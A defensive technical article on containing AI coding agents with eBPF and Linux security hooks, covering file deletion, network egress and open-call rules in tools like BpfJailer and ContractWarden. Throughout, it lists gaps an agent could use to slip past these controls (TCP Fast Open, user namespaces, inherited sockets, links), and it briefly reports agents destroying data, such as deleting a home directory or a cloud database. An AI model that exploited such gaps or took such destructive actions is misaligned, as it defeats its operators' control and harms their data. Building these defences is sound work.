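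Bind mounts cause the most trouble for rules that compare paths. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second place in the tree. If `/srv/data` also appears at `/work/input`, then `rm /work/input/data.csv` deletes the file in `/srv/data`, but a rule that compares the caller's path with `/srv/data` would miss it.

BpfJailer can't reliably block the unwanted bind mounts with the existing hook, `sb_mount`, because the hook receives the source directory as text. A program that looked up that path could reach a different directory from the one the kernel then mounts. In *Add bpf_kern_path and bpf_path_put kfuncs*, Viro (2025) called the hook "rife with TOCTOU issues" and noted that newer syscalls split the job into copying a tree and attaching it, possibly in different processes. In *Replace security_sb_mount with granular mount hooks*, Liu (2026) proposed separate hooks that receive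 directories the kernel has already found. Liu was still asking for reviews in July 2026.

Instead, BpfJailer works out one standard path for each file:

1. It lists all mounts in the view of the file tree that belongs to process 1, the first process on the machine.
2. Where several mounts lead to the same directory, it chooses the oldest.
3. It walks up through directories and mounts until it reaches the root of that view.
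4. It matches the resulting path, or treats the file as untracked if it never reaches the root.

A bind mount added later is never the oldest, so `/work/input/data.csv` still matches the rule for `/srv/data/`. To keep this path reliable, BpfJailer uses security hooks to guard against mounting, unmounting and renaming directories along it. It also refuses hard links to protected files, since a link elsewhere would give the file a different path.

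An agent without root may still be able to create bind mounts inside a user namespace, where an ordinary user has some of root's powers over a private view of the system. An enforcer can block new user namespaces at the `userns_create` hook, but rootless containers and browser sandboxes also use them, so this may break the agent's web tests.

### Replaced files, links and containers

| Case | Rule by inode | Rule by path |
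|---|---|---|
| File created later | Works only with a walk up the directories | Works |
| Editor that replaces the file on save | An entry for the old file no longer applies | Works |
| Hard link in another directory | Works if the file has its own entry | Fails unless the enforcer refuses new links |
| Symbolic link | Works if the service listed the target | Works if the rule names the target's real path |
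| Bind mount | Works | Works only with one standard path per file |
| Container | The file's inode may differ from the host's | The host's path may include a changing identifier |

Many editors save a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the original, as `sed -i` does. If the user edits `data.csv` this way, the new file has a new inode but the map still holds the old one, so the agent can delete `data.csv`. Git also replaces tracked files when the user switches branches, giving them new inodes. Listing the directory in the map solves this. Alternatively, a program on `inode_rename` can copy the old file's entry to its replacement. The hook runs before the rename, so a failed rename leaves an unnecessary entry.

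Hard links can also make an inode rule too broad. When Git clones a repository on the same filesystem, it normally creates hard links to the original's stored objects instead of copying them. If those objects have their own entries, the agent can't delete its clone, even though the original would remain intact. The package managers pnpm and uv link files from a shared cache in a similar way. A path rule blocks the clone itself because it prevents Git from creating the links. It also doesn't cover links that existed before the policy, which the administrator can list with `find /srv/data -type f -links +1`.

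A hard link is a poor backup. It keeps the data if the agent deletes the original name, but both names refer to the same file, so truncating it through one name also empties it for the other.

Running `rm` on a symbolic link removes the link and leaves its target alone, while redirecting output into the link empties the target. The hook receives the link or the target, whichever the call would change. The usual mistake is to list a link in the contract instead of the directory it points to. Projects often keep `data` as a symbolic link to a larger disk, and ContractWarden doesn't follow such links when it expands a directory into entries, so the contract has to list the directory on the larger disk.

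Containers usually see their files through overlayfs, which combines read-only layers with a writable one and has its own inodes. An entry the service made from the host's copy of a file may not match the inode the hook receives when the container deletes the file. It is safer to look up the file through the container's own view after the container has started. Host directories bind-mounted into the container don't have this problem, because their inodes are the same in the host and the container. BpfJailer's path rules don't apply to a filesystem that exists only in the container's private view, because the walk never reaches the host's root.

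### Leaving room for builds and version control

Software development involves constantly deleting files. Compilers remove temporary files, `make clean` removes whole directories, and package managers replace old versions of libraries. Wisehart notes that Meta's agents must be able to do most development work, often with older programs that weren't written to run under restrictions.

If an administrator protects an entire project, Git can stop working. To record a change, Git writes a new index to `.git/index.lock` and renames it over `.git/index`. If the enforcer refuses the rename, the commit fails. Git then tries to delete the lock file, but the enforcer refuses that too. The lock file stays, and the user's own Git commands stop with a message that another Git process seems to be running. SQLite has a similar problem because, in its default mode, it completes each transaction by deleting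 a journal file.

Blocking the agent from creating files in the protected directory makes such failures happen earlier and leaves nothing behind. The block has to happen at `inode_create`, because the kernel has already created the file by the time `file_open` runs. Cui and colleagues found that the version of ActPlane they tested left an empty file after a refusal.

It is better to allow deletion only in the directories where the agent works. The eBPF program walks up the directory tree from the file and applies the rule for the first listed directory it reaches.

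| Directory | Deletion by the agent |
|---|---|
| `/home/user/project` | Allowed |
| `/home/user/project/data` | Refused |
| `/home/user/.cache/uv` | Allowed |
| Anything else | Refused |

For `project/build/main.o`, the walk finds no entry for `build`, then finds `project` and allows the deletion. For `project/data/may.csv`, it finds `data` first and blocks the deletion. For `/home/user/thesis.tex`, it finds no entry and blocks the deletion. If an agent set HOME wrongly and tried to delete the home directory, as GPT-5.6 did, it would delete the project's build files and source code but not the user's other work.

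This arrangement also means that if the walk runs out of levels or a map entry is missing, the enforcer normally refuses a deletion it should have allowed, and no file is lost. The exception is a missing entry for a refused directory inside an allowed one, such as `data` here. The agent could also move a file into `project` and delete it there, so the program on `inode_rename` has to check both the source and destination directories. A program on `inode_link` has to refuse links from refused directories into allowed ones, because the agent could truncate a file through such a link.

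Zheng and colleagues found that projects' own rules rarely name every path, so someone still has to decide what goes in the table. Running the hook for a while in a mode that records deletions without blocking them, as Tracee does, shows which directories builds and package managers need to delete files from.

The source code remains exposed because Git has to be able to replace it. The kernel can't distinguish a `git switch` that the user wanted from a `git reset --hard` that discards uncommitted work, since both replace files in the same directory. The administrator therefore needs copies of those files that the agent can't reach, such as frequent filesystem snapshots owned by root or a second repository that receives every commit.

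## Blocking network connections

An agent that can't delete files on its own machine may still be able to destroy data elsewhere, as PocketOS found when it lost its cloud database. To prevent this, the enforcer has to control which addresses the agent's processes can reach. It can check each `connect` call using eBPF programs attached to the agent's cgroup, or one attached to the security hook `socket_connect`.

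| | Cgroup programs `connect4` and `connect6` | Security hook `socket_connect` |
|---|---|---|
| What the program receives | The address and port, and the socket's family, type and protocol | The socket and the kernel's copy of the address |
| Addresses covered | IPv4 in one program, IPv6 in the other | All kinds, including Unix sockets |
| How it refuses | Returns 0, and the caller gets EPERM | Returns an error such as -EPERM |
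| Can it redirect? | Yes, by writing a new address or port | No |
| Whose rules apply | Those of the cgroup recorded on the socket | Those the program looks up, normally for the calling process |

Attaching only `connect4` leaves IPv6 unrestricted. An IPv6 socket can also reach an IPv4 address written in IPv6 form, such as `::ffff:10.0.0.5`, and the kernel passes that call to `connect6`. Java programs often connect this way. It is also easy to forget IPv6 at the security hook. The sample program in eunomia-dev's *eBPF Tutorial by Example 19* refuses connections to 1.1.1.1 but allows every address that isn't IPv4. That is enough for a demonstration, but a real policy needs a rule for every kind of address.

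eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR* includes an example of redirection. When a client connects to 1.2.3.4 on port 60000, `connect4` stores that address with the socket and replaces it with 127.0.0.1 and port 60123, where a local service listens. If the client later asks which address it reached, a `getpeername4` program returns the original one.

Redirecting connections with `connect4` can conflict with a rule on the `socket_connect` security hook. In the Linux kernel source, `connect4` programs run from the protocol's own code, after `socket_connect`, so the security hook receives the original address. If `connect4` redirects all connections to a proxy and a program on `socket_connect` allows only the proxy's address, that program refuses every connection not already addressed to the proxy before `connect4` can redirect it.

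### Several programs on one cgroup

A cgroup may already have a program on `connect`, such as one that a container system uses to balance load. For each cgroup, the kernel keeps a list of the group's own programs followed by those of its parent groups. According to the kernel source in TOMOYO Linux's *Linux/kernel/bpf/cgroup.c*, every program on the list runs, and if any returns 0, the kernel refuses the connection even if the others return 1. Each program receives the address as the previous one left it, so if a group's program redirects a connection, a parent group's rule applies to the new address.

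eBPF Docs describes the opposite for security-hook programs attached to a cgroup, where one program's permission would be enough. In the kernel source, these programs go through the same function as the others, so one refusal blocks the call.

A flag set at attachment determines whether a parent group's program stays on the list when a child group attaches its own. With `BPF_F_ALLOW_MULTI`, the parent's program always stays. With `BPF_F_ALLOW_OVERRIDE`, the child's program replaces it. With neither flag, the kernel rejects new programs of that type on child groups. An enforcer should use `BPF_F_ALLOW_MULTI`, which is always set for programs attached through links. Under `BPF_F_ALLOW_OVERRIDE`, a container system could accidentally remove the agent's limits by attaching its own program to a subgroup.

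### One proxy and nothing else

Suppose the agent's cgroup may reach a proxy at 10.0.0.5 on port 443 and no other address. The IPv4 program is short:

```c
SEC("cgroup/connect4")
int agent_connect4(struct bpf_sock_addr *ctx)
{
    if (ctx->type != SOCK_STREAM)
        return 0;
    if (ctx->user_ip4 != bpf_htonl(0x0a000005))   /* 10.0.0.5 */
        return 0;
    if (ctx->user_port != bpf_htons(443))
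        return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

The `connect6` program allows `::ffff:10.0.0.5` on the same port and refuses every other IPv6 address. Two more programs, on `sendmsg4` and `sendmsg6`, return 0 for every datagram that a process sends to an address.

The address and port arrive in network byte order, which is the reverse of the order a PC uses. On a PC, port 443 reads as 47873, so a program that compares it with 443 without converting it first never finds a match. That mistake would cut the agent off from its proxy in this program, which someone would soon notice, but it would leave ports open in a program that blocks a list of them.

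The agent now tries to use the network three times. It runs `curl https://pypi.org/` with `HTTPS_PROXY` set to the proxy, then runs a script that ignores this setting and connects directly to 203.0.113.7. Finally, another program tries to look up a name at the DNS server 10.0.0.2.

| Step | `curl` | The script | The DNS query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 10.0.0.5, port 443, TCP | 203.0.113.7, port 443, TCP | 10.0.0.2, port 53, UDP |
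| Check the socket type | Stream, so it continues | Stream, so it continues | Datagram, so it returns 0 |
| Check the address | Matches | Differs, so it returns 0 | Does not happen |
| Check the port | Matches, so it returns 1 | Does not happen | Does not happen |
| Result | The kernel sends the first packet | EPERM, and no packet leaves | EPERM, and no query leaves |

`curl` doesn't need DNS here, because it sends the name `pypi.org` to the proxy, which looks up the address. Programs that ignore the proxy setting have to look up addresses themselves. The GNU C library connects its UDP socket to the DNS server before sending a query, so `connect4` refuses the lookup. The musl library, which Alpine Linux uses, sends the query without connecting, so `sendmsg4` refuses it. Linux kernel tests confirm that when an eBPF program refuses a call on a datagram socket, the caller gets EPERM there too.

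The rule also blocks 127.0.0.1, so the agent can't test a web server it has just started. Allowing every local port would let the agent reach every other service on the machine. Allowing only a small range of ports reserved for the agent's tests is safer.

### What a rule on `connect` misses

A process can send data without calling `connect`, or can call it on a socket that another cgroup's rules cover.

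| Route | Do the cgroup `connect` programs run? | Does `socket_connect` run? | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A datagram sent to an address without connecting | No | No | `sendmsg4` and `sendmsg6`, or `socket_sendmsg` |
| A connection set up by the first send | Yes | No | A destination check in `socket_sendmsg` |
| A connection opened before the rule applied | No | No | A check on every send in `socket_sendmsg` |
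| A new connection on a socket from another cgroup | Only that cgroup's programs | Yes | Security hooks that identify the calling process |
| A Unix socket to a service with network access | No | Yes, but not for datagrams sent without connecting | `unix_stream_connect` and `unix_may_send` |

A program that uses UDP can name a new destination in each send, so the enforcer has to check sends as well as connections. It can do this at the `socket_sendmsg` security hook. When a program uses the `sendmmsg` syscall, which can send up to 1,024 messages at once, the kernel skips the hook for any message with the same destination as the last one it checked and sent. Messages still can't reach a refused destination this way, but a program that counts messages at this hook will count too few.

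**Connections set up by the first send.** TCP Fast Open lets a client include data in the first packet of a connection, so one send call both connects and sends. Buffet (2026), in *[PATCH v2 1/2] landlock*, points out that the documentation for `socket_connect`, which describes the hook as controlling connections to remote addresses, has been wrong since Linux gained this feature. Vargas (2026), in *AppArmor*, explains that the kernel calls the hook only from the `connect` syscall, so a Fast Open send bypasses it. Landlock, SELinux, TOMOYO and AppArmor had this gap in June 2026.

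Kernel developers have been fixing each module separately. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-63828* (2026) records the fix for AppArmor in July, and BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72243* (2026) records the one for SELinux in August. These fixes don't cover an administrator's own eBPF program, which needs the same change. When a send on a stream socket includes a destination, a program on `socket_sendmsg` has to apply the `connect` rule to that destination. The cgroup programs don't have this gap because their check is inside the function that both kinds of connection use, as Google's copy of the kernel source shows.

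**Other protocols.** A rule for one protocol may not cover a closely related one. *[PATCH 0/6] landlock* reports that Landlock's TCP rules didn't restrict Multipath TCP, which can spread one connection over several network links. Go's standard library has used Multipath TCP by default for listening since version 1.24. Some protocols also lack the cgroup check on `connect`, and ping sockets gained theirs only later.

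The enforcer can avoid much of this by refusing unwanted sockets when a process creates them. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK* describes a cgroup program that runs when a process creates an IPv4 or IPv6 socket and can check the socket's type. The `socket_create` security hook also covers other kinds of socket, such as the vsock sockets that connect a virtual machine to its host.

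**Existing connections.** If an administrator applies a rule while the agent is running, the agent can keep using the connections it has open. An agent can also inherit an open connection from its launcher. A program on `socket_sendmsg` can block further sends on both kinds of connection, because the hook runs on every send, including when a process calls `write` on a socket. Before starting the agent, the launcher should also close every descriptor the agent doesn't need.

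A `connect` check does not cover connections that the agent receives. If the agent runs a server that other machines can reach, it can send data to any client that connects. A firewall rule that blocks incoming connections prevents this, as does an eBPF program on the `socket_listen` hook.

**Sockets from other processes.** The kernel records a cgroup on each socket when a process creates it. According to TOMOYO Linux, the kernel uses this record to choose which cgroup programs to run, whichever process makes the call. The agent's `connect4` program therefore doesn't run for a socket that the agent received from a process outside its group, or for one that a process opened before joining the group. A `socket_connect` program attached to a single cgroup doesn't run for these sockets either, because the kernel selects it in the same way.

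An ordinary security-hook program can look up the caller's label in task storage, so it can apply the agent's rules to any socket the agent uses. The enforcer can also use the `file_receive` hook to block sockets that other processes pass to the agent. If the agent creates a socket and passes it to another process, the agent's cgroup rules still apply because the socket records the agent's cgroup.

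**Local services.** Local services, like the job scheduler mentioned earlier, can also make connections for the agent. For instance, a container daemon can download an image. On machines that use systemd-resolved, a program may send its DNS lookup to that service over a Unix socket. The service then queries the DNS server itself, so the agent's `connect4` and `sendmsg4` programs never run.

A program can bypass a connection filter by accident when another service makes the connection for it. GitHub restricts the network access of its deployment scripts so that they don't depend on github.com, which may be down when engineers need to deploy a fix. It describes a script that calls an internal service, which then downloads a file from GitHub. A filter on the script's own connections can't block that download.

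For Unix sockets, the `socket_connect` hook receives the path as text, and the path can lead to a different socket by the time the kernel looks it up. The `unix_stream_connect` hook is more reliable because it runs after the kernel has found the receiving socket, as does `unix_may_send` for datagrams. According to Wisehart, Meta has added or plans to add separate controls to BpfJailer for connecting and sending on Unix sockets, for vsock, and for D-Bus, the message system that many Linux desktop and system services use.

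### Following data after a process reads it

Rules about destinations apply regardless of what a process has read. An administrator might want to let an agent use the internet and analyse `customers.csv`, but not send the file's contents anywhere. ContractWarden's `no_egress` setting is meant for such files. A process that reads a file with this setting loses network access.

Cui and colleagues give each process and each supported object a state with two parts. L is a set of bits that records which tasks have influenced it, and E is a single bit that means "no network access". When data could flow from one to another, ContractWarden combines their states:

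⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a bit that is 1 on either side is 1 in the result. A process can't recover network access by reading something harmless, because combining states never changes a 1 back to 0. Here process A reads the protected file and process B reads only A's summary of it:

| Event | E for A | E for `summary.txt` | E for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
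| A connects to a server and sends a request | 0 | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| A opens `customers.csv` | 1 | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| A sends more data on the same connection | 1 | 0 | 0 | EPERM |
| A opens `summary.txt` for writing | 1 | 1 | 0 | Allowed |
| B opens `summary.txt` for reading | 1 | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| B tries to create an internet socket | 1 | 1 | 1 | EPERM |

ContractWarden checks E when a process creates a socket, connects it and sends data. The check on sending is necessary because A was already connected when it opened the file. In all 30 test runs, a send on such a connection worked before the process read the file and failed afterwards. ContractWarden blocked all four calls that Cui and colleagues tested: `send`, `sendto`, `sendmsg` and `write`. The restriction also followed data through a regular file, a named pipe, an anonymous pipe and two kinds of Unix socket connection in every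 run.

The version of ActPlane in the comparison had no check at the sending stage and didn't follow data through Unix sockets. However, Cui and colleagues ran each ActPlane test only once and chose the tests to suit ContractWarden's aims.

The method restricts processes more than necessary because it tracks only what a process could have written. For example, process A might read `customers.csv`, then open a shared build log and add the line "build finished". Every process that later reads the log loses network access, even though the log contains no customer data.

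The harness is likely to be affected most. It normally reads a command's output through a pipe, so if the agent runs `head customers.csv`, `head` passes the restriction to the harness along with the output. The harness can then no longer contact a model hosted elsewhere, and the session stops. In a sense this is correct, since sending the output to the model's provider also lets the data leave the machine. `no_egress` therefore mainly suits commands whose output the harness never reads, or setups where the model runs on the same machine. A local model server would become restricted too, which is acceptable only if it doesn't need the internet. Cui and colleagues have not yet tested realistic agent workloads.

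ContractWarden also has no list of permitted destinations, so a restricted process can't even use an approved proxy. Restoring access would require a trusted step, such as a program that verifiably removes the private fields and releases the rest. Cui and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Domain names and IP addresses

Administrators think of rules in terms of domain names, such as "the agent may reach pypi.org", but `connect` receives only an IP address. The name lookup happens earlier, in a separate exchange and sometimes in another process. Many enforcers therefore filter by address. According to Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents*, Vigil checks each connection against a map of blocked IPv4 addresses, and its profiles list permitted networks as address ranges.

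A list of allowed IP addresses is a poor substitute for a list of domain names. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same address, so allowing one site's address allows the others too. Addresses also change, so a list may block a permitted site within hours of being made. GitHub first considered filtering packets by IP address but decided that keeping the list current would be very hard because so many systems change so quickly.

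GitHub now uses DNS to connect names with traffic:

1. A launcher puts the deployment script in its own cgroup, so the rules don't affect customer traffic on the same machine.
2. A `connect4` program redirects connections to port 53, the DNS port, to a local DNS proxy.
3. The proxy checks each requested name against a list of blocked domains.
4. The proxy records its decision in a map, and another eBPF program, which runs on each packet that leaves the cgroup, allows or drops the traffic.

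The packet program also stores the process number for each DNS request, so the proxy can log the command responsible, such as `curl github.com`. The team that owns the script can then find the cause. GitHub put the system into use after a six-month rollout. According to InfoQ (2026), the system is meant to block these calls before they cause incidents.

GitHub's published `connect4` example is simplified and doesn't cover DNS queries sent without connecting, which need the same redirection at `sendmsg4`. Some DNS clients also reject a reply from an unexpected address, so a `recvmsg4` program has to restore the address the client originally queried. Refusing `connect` gives the agent a more helpful error than dropping packets. The agent gets EPERM at once, whereas TCP treats a dropped packet as lost and tries again, so the agent may wait a long time for a timeout.

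A list of blocked names works well for catching accidental dependencies, which was GitHub's goal. An agent can more easily connect to an address without a DNS lookup, for example because it found the address in a configuration file, so it is safer to allow only addresses that the DNS proxy has recently returned for permitted names. If `pypi.org` resolves to 203.0.113.20 with a TTL of 60 seconds, the proxy adds that address to a map before it answers, and `connect4` allows connections to it until the entry expires.

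The expiry time is a compromise. Removing an address as soon as the 60 seconds are over breaks some programs that reuse it much later, but keeping it longer allows connections to old addresses. The rule also can't distinguish between two sites that share 203.0.113.20.

### A filtering proxy as the only exit

The worked example avoids most of these problems because the kernel only has to match one address, which the administrator controls. The proxy applies the rules about domain names. When `curl` needs `pypi.org`, it connects to the proxy and sends `CONNECT pypi.org:443`. The proxy checks the name, looks up the address itself and opens the connection. The agent never chooses the address, so changes in DNS don't affect the kernel's rule.

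| Design | Where the name is checked | Changing addresses | Several sites on one address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address list in a map | Nowhere | The list becomes out of date | Can't separate them |
| Addresses learned from DNS | In the DNS proxy | Follows them, with some delay | Can't separate them |
| Filtering proxy | In the proxy, for each connection | Follows them | Can separate them if the proxy also checks the encrypted connection |

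The last case needs an extra check because the agent's program could ask the proxy for one site and then, in encrypted traffic, request another at the same address. The proxy can compare the name in the `CONNECT` request with the name the program sends when it sets up encryption, if that name is readable. To be certain which site the program requests, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic.

The proxy also has to run outside the agent's cgroup, since the agent's rules would otherwise block the proxy's outgoing connections. The agent must not have access to the proxy's configuration. The proxy should check the address a name resolves to as well as the name itself, because a permitted name could resolve to a server on the internal network that the agent isn't supposed to use.

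Programs that ignore `HTTPS_PROXY` get EPERM when they try to connect directly. An administrator can replace such a program or use `connect4` to redirect its connections to the proxy. Redirection requires a proxy that accepts connections without a `CONNECT` request and can identify the intended site from the TLS handshake or the saved original address. DNS must also work inside the cgroup, because these programs look up the name before they connect. For most agents, setting the variable and blocking connections that bypass the proxy is simpler.

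A rule based on domain names still can't distinguish between requests to the same site. Suppose a coding agent has to deploy software through the cloud provider that also stores the company's database. Permitting the provider's domain allows the deployment, but it also allows the kind of request that deleted PocketOS's data. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* recommends using a decrypting proxy to decide which requests to allow, and eBPF to limit where the agent can connect. Tigera sells agent-security software, but this division is sensible because an eBPF program on `connect` runs before there is a request to inspect.

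Decryption requires the agent's programs to trust the proxy's certificates, and it breaks programs that accept only a particular site's certificate. The proxy also handles passwords and access keys in readable form. This can be an advantage if the proxy stores the keys itself and adds them only to approved requests, because the agent then has no key to use for anything else.

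## What reliable blocking of open calls requires

Deleting a file does one thing, but opening a file can do several. For the command `python report.py > data.csv`, the shell makes this call:

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "data.csv", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666)
```

The kernel creates `data.csv` if it doesn't exist and empties it if it does. Either way, the shell gets a file descriptor, which Python inherits and can write to for as long as it runs.

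Programs also open files far more often than they delete them. Even `cat data.csv` opens the C library and usually some language settings before `data.csv`. Wrongly blocking an open may therefore keep a program from starting, while wrongly blocking a deletion only leaves a file on the disk.

### The order of an open

On a local filesystem such as ext4, current kernels handle the shell's call in this order:

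1. The kernel checks the flags and copies the file name into its own memory.
2. It follows the path to the directory that should contain the name.
3. It looks up the name. If no such file exists, it calls the `inode_create` hook and then creates an empty file.
4. If the name is a symbolic link, it continues with the link's target.
5. If the file already existed, it checks the caller's ordinary permissions on it.
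6. It calls the `file_open` hook.
7. It runs the filesystem's or device's own open function and then, on newer kernels, calls `file_post_open`.
8. If the file already existed, it calls `file_truncate` and empties the file.
9. It places the file in the caller's descriptor table and returns the descriptor.

What a refusal leaves behind depends on the hook.

| Hook that refuses | If `data.csv` existed | If it did not exist |
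|---|---|---|
| `inode_create` | The open continues, because there is nothing to create | No file |
| `file_open` | Contents intact | An empty file |
| `file_post_open` | Contents intact, but the open function has run | An empty file |
| `file_truncate` | Contents intact, and the open fails | The hook doesn't run |

The open function matters mostly for devices. Opening `/dev/watchdog`, for example, starts a timer that restarts the machine unless a program keeps resetting it. Refusing the call at `file_open` prevents the timer from starting, but by `file_post_open` it is already running.

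For a reliable block on opens, the enforcer has to meet five conditions:

- Every route to the file passes a hook that the enforcer uses.
- The decision depends on the file that the kernel found, not on the name the caller gave.
- The refusal comes before the call changes anything.
- The rule covers access that a process already has or receives from another process.
- A missing map entry or a failed load leads to a refusal.

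### Refusing write access

An agent often needs to read `data.csv` without changing it. This program allows reads and refuses any open that could alter a protected file:

```c
SEC("lsm/file_open")
int BPF_PROG(read_only, struct file *file, int ret)
{
    if (ret)
        return ret;
    if (!caller_is_agent() || !is_protected(file->f_inode))
        return 0;
    if ((file->f_mode & FMODE_WRITE) || (file->f_flags & O_TRUNC))
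        return -EPERM;
    return 0;
}
```

The program meets the condition about the decision because it checks the inode that the kernel reached. It checks for `O_TRUNC` separately to catch read-only opens that truncate. The flag is still in `f_flags` when `file_open` runs, and the kernel clears it later in the open. `FMODE_WRITE` and `O_TRUNC` are C macros, which the kernel's type information leaves out, so the program has to define them itself.

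Letting an agent add lines to a log without changing the earlier ones is harder. The program could allow write access only with `O_APPEND`, which sends every write to the end of the file. But a process can remove that flag from an open descriptor with `fcntl`, so the enforcer would also need a program on the `file_fcntl` hook. Setting the filesystem's append-only attribute on the log is simpler. The kernel then refuses to truncate or delete the log, or to open it for writing without `O_APPEND`, although these restrictions apply to every user.

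In a container, `f_inode` may belong to overlayfs instead of the filesystem that stores the data. In mid-2026 kernel developers added a function that finds the underlying inode. *[PATCH] bpf* (Brauner, 2026) changed it to accept an open file, so that a systemd eBPF program could use it when a process runs or maps a file. A later version, processed by the kernel testing service syzbot, renames it `bpf_real_data_inode` and carries a warning that it still returns the overlay's inode for anything other than a regular file. No released kernel had the function then, so older systems still have to look up files through the container's own view.

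### Stopping the kernel from creating the file

The order of steps in an open call explains why Cui and colleagues found an empty file after ActPlane refused a create, and why Elastic's `touch` test left one too. Any enforcer that relies on `file_open` alone will also leave an empty file when it refuses a create.

An empty file can do harm. The build tool `make` skips a step if its output is newer than its inputs, so an empty `results.csv` can stop it from producing the real one. Some programs treat the mere presence of a file as a lock or a signal to stop.

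A program attached to the `inode_create` hook can block the creation of a file. It receives the directory's inode and the new file's name, but the file has no inode yet, so the rule has to apply to the directory. ContractWarden uses this hook to refuse new files in protected directories. Separate hooks cover new directories (`inode_mkdir`), symbolic links (`inode_symlink`), and devices and named pipes (`inode_mknod`).

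An open call can succeed even after `inode_create` refuses to create the file. If the kernel has no record of the name in memory, it calls the hook before it checks the disk. When the hook refuses, the kernel saves the error, drops the request to create a file and looks for an existing one. If the file exists, the kernel opens the file normally and discards the error. The enforcer's log may therefore show a refused creation for a call that succeeded, and a program on `inode_create` can't protect files that already exist.

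With the flag `O_TMPFILE`, a process can create a file that has no name. The kernel doesn't call `inode_create` then, but it does call `file_open`. If the open is refused, the file disappears because nothing refers to it. If the process later gives the file a name, the kernel calls `inode_link`.

Some network filesystems, including NFS version 4, combine the lookup, creation and opening of a file in one request to the server. The kernel calls `inode_create` before sending the request if the caller asked to create a file, but it calls `file_open` only after the server has replied. The request can include an instruction to empty the file, so a refusal at `file_open` may come after the data is gone. Mounting the share read-only for the agent prevents this, because the kernel removes the instruction before it sends the request. Restricting the agent's account on the server also works.

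### Routes that skip the `file_open` hook

`open`, `openat`, `creat` and their 32-bit versions all reach the kernel function that calls `file_open`, as do `openat2` and io_uring. When a process runs a program, the kernel opens the program's file through the same function.

`truncate` doesn't open the file, so `file_open` never runs. In Linux 6.13, the call has its own check at `path_truncate`, just before the kernel shortens the file. By then the kernel has already broken any lease (a promise much like a delegation) on the file. A refused `truncate` can therefore make a file server give up its cached copy, but the data stays intact.

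A process can also open a file with `O_PATH`, which returns a descriptor that only marks a location. The kernel skips `file_open` for these opens. An enforcer normally doesn't need to block them, because the process can't read or write through the descriptor, and the kernel ignores `O_CREAT` and `O_TRUNC` when `openat` includes `O_PATH`. To reach the contents, the process has to open the file again, which triggers `file_open`. If the process deletes a file relative to an `O_PATH` directory descriptor, the kernel still calls `inode_unlink`.

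The agent can also reach the data by opening the disk that holds it. Opening `/dev/sda2` goes through `file_open`, but with the device's inode, so an entry for `data.csv` doesn't match. Ordinary users can't open disks, but on many distributions members of the `disk` group can. The agent's user shouldn't be in that group, and the enforcer can stop the agent from opening any block device.

### Access that a process already has

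The kernel calls `file_open` once, when a process opens a file, and the process can use the resulting descriptor until closing it. Later checks depend on how the process got its access.

| What the process has | Later check |
|---|---|
| A descriptor from before the rule | `file_permission`, on each read or write |
| A descriptor that another process sends | `file_receive`, when it arrives |
| A descriptor that it wants to map into memory | `mmap_file`, when it asks for the mapping |
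| A mapping from before the rule | None |

If the agent has `data.csv` open for writing when the administrator adds it to the protected files, a program on the `file_permission` hook would refuse the next `write`. It would also refuse `fallocate`, which can erase part of a file without writing to it. This adds overhead, because the hook runs for every read and write on the machine, and most of those have nothing to do with the agent.

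ContractWarden uses `file_permission` to check pipes and writes to sockets, but checks regular files when a process opens them. A "deny" rule added during a run therefore probably doesn't affect a regular file the agent already has open. The start-up gate makes this less serious, because the agent can't open anything before its contract is in place. However, no security hook runs for each descriptor the agent inherits, so the launcher has to close those first.

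Landlock's developers face the same choice between checking at the open and checking at each use. *[RFC] Landlock* (Suess, 2026) responds to Tingmao Wang's proposal for Landlock rules that a supervisor can change while a program runs. When a process opens a file, Landlock currently checks whether the process may later truncate it through that descriptor. Wang could keep this behaviour, but the supervisor would then have to grant the right in advance. Wang could instead check the current rules at each truncation, which requires another walk up the path. Wang found this more natural for users but slower, and the prototype only partly implemented it.

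It is usually enough to check an agent's access when it opens a file and to restart the agent after an urgent policy change. Administrators who expect to revoke access during a run also need the `file_permission` hook.

**Received descriptors.** A process can send an open file to another process over a Unix socket. The receiver never calls `openat`, so only the `file_receive` hook can stop it from gaining access. The same hook runs when a process copies a descriptor out of another process with `pidfd_getfd`. An eBPF program attached to `file_receive` should apply the same test as the one on `file_open`, because refusing all received files would break programs that legitimately share them.

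**Memory mappings.** A process can change a file through memory only with a writable shared mapping, which the kernel allows only if the process opened the file for both reading and writing. Refusing write access when the file is opened therefore also prevents new writable shared mappings. A process can't get around this by creating a read-only shared mapping and requesting write access later. It can make a private mapping writable, but the changes stay in its own memory.

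`mmap_file` is more useful for controlling which code a process runs. According to Wisehart, BpfJailer checks signatures at this hook when a process maps a file as executable, so the check covers shared libraries as well as the main program.

No hook can withdraw a mapping that already exists. The process makes no syscall when it changes the mapped memory, and closing the descriptor doesn't remove the mapping. To withdraw access completely, the administrator has to end the process.

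### Missing entries and failed loads

With no eBPF program attached, BPF LSM allows everything. *BPFize Your Kernel Subsystem* (Liu, 2025) shows that for each security hook, the kernel contains a small function, such as `bpf_lsm_file_open`, that only returns 0, and 0 means the operation is allowed. When an eBPF program is attached, the kernel also runs that program and uses its return value instead. If the verifier rejects the program, or the loader exits without pinning the link, only the built-in function runs, and it returns 0.

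The hook can't supply a safe default, so the launcher that starts the agent has to. It should confirm that every required program, including those on `inode_create` and `file_truncate`, is attached before releasing the agent. If only the `file_open` program loaded, tests that try to read a protected file would pass even though the agent could still leave empty files.

This strictness makes the agent depend on the enforcer. Meta's virtual machines had this problem, partly because the system that starts BpfJailer and the one that starts containers don't coordinate. For an agent, starting late is usually better than running without a policy.

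For map entries, the best default depends on what the caller wants to do.

| Request | If no entry matches | Entries the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Create, write or truncate | Refuse | The project, caches, temporary directories, `/dev/null` and the terminal |
| Read | Allow | Refusals for keys, passwords and private data |

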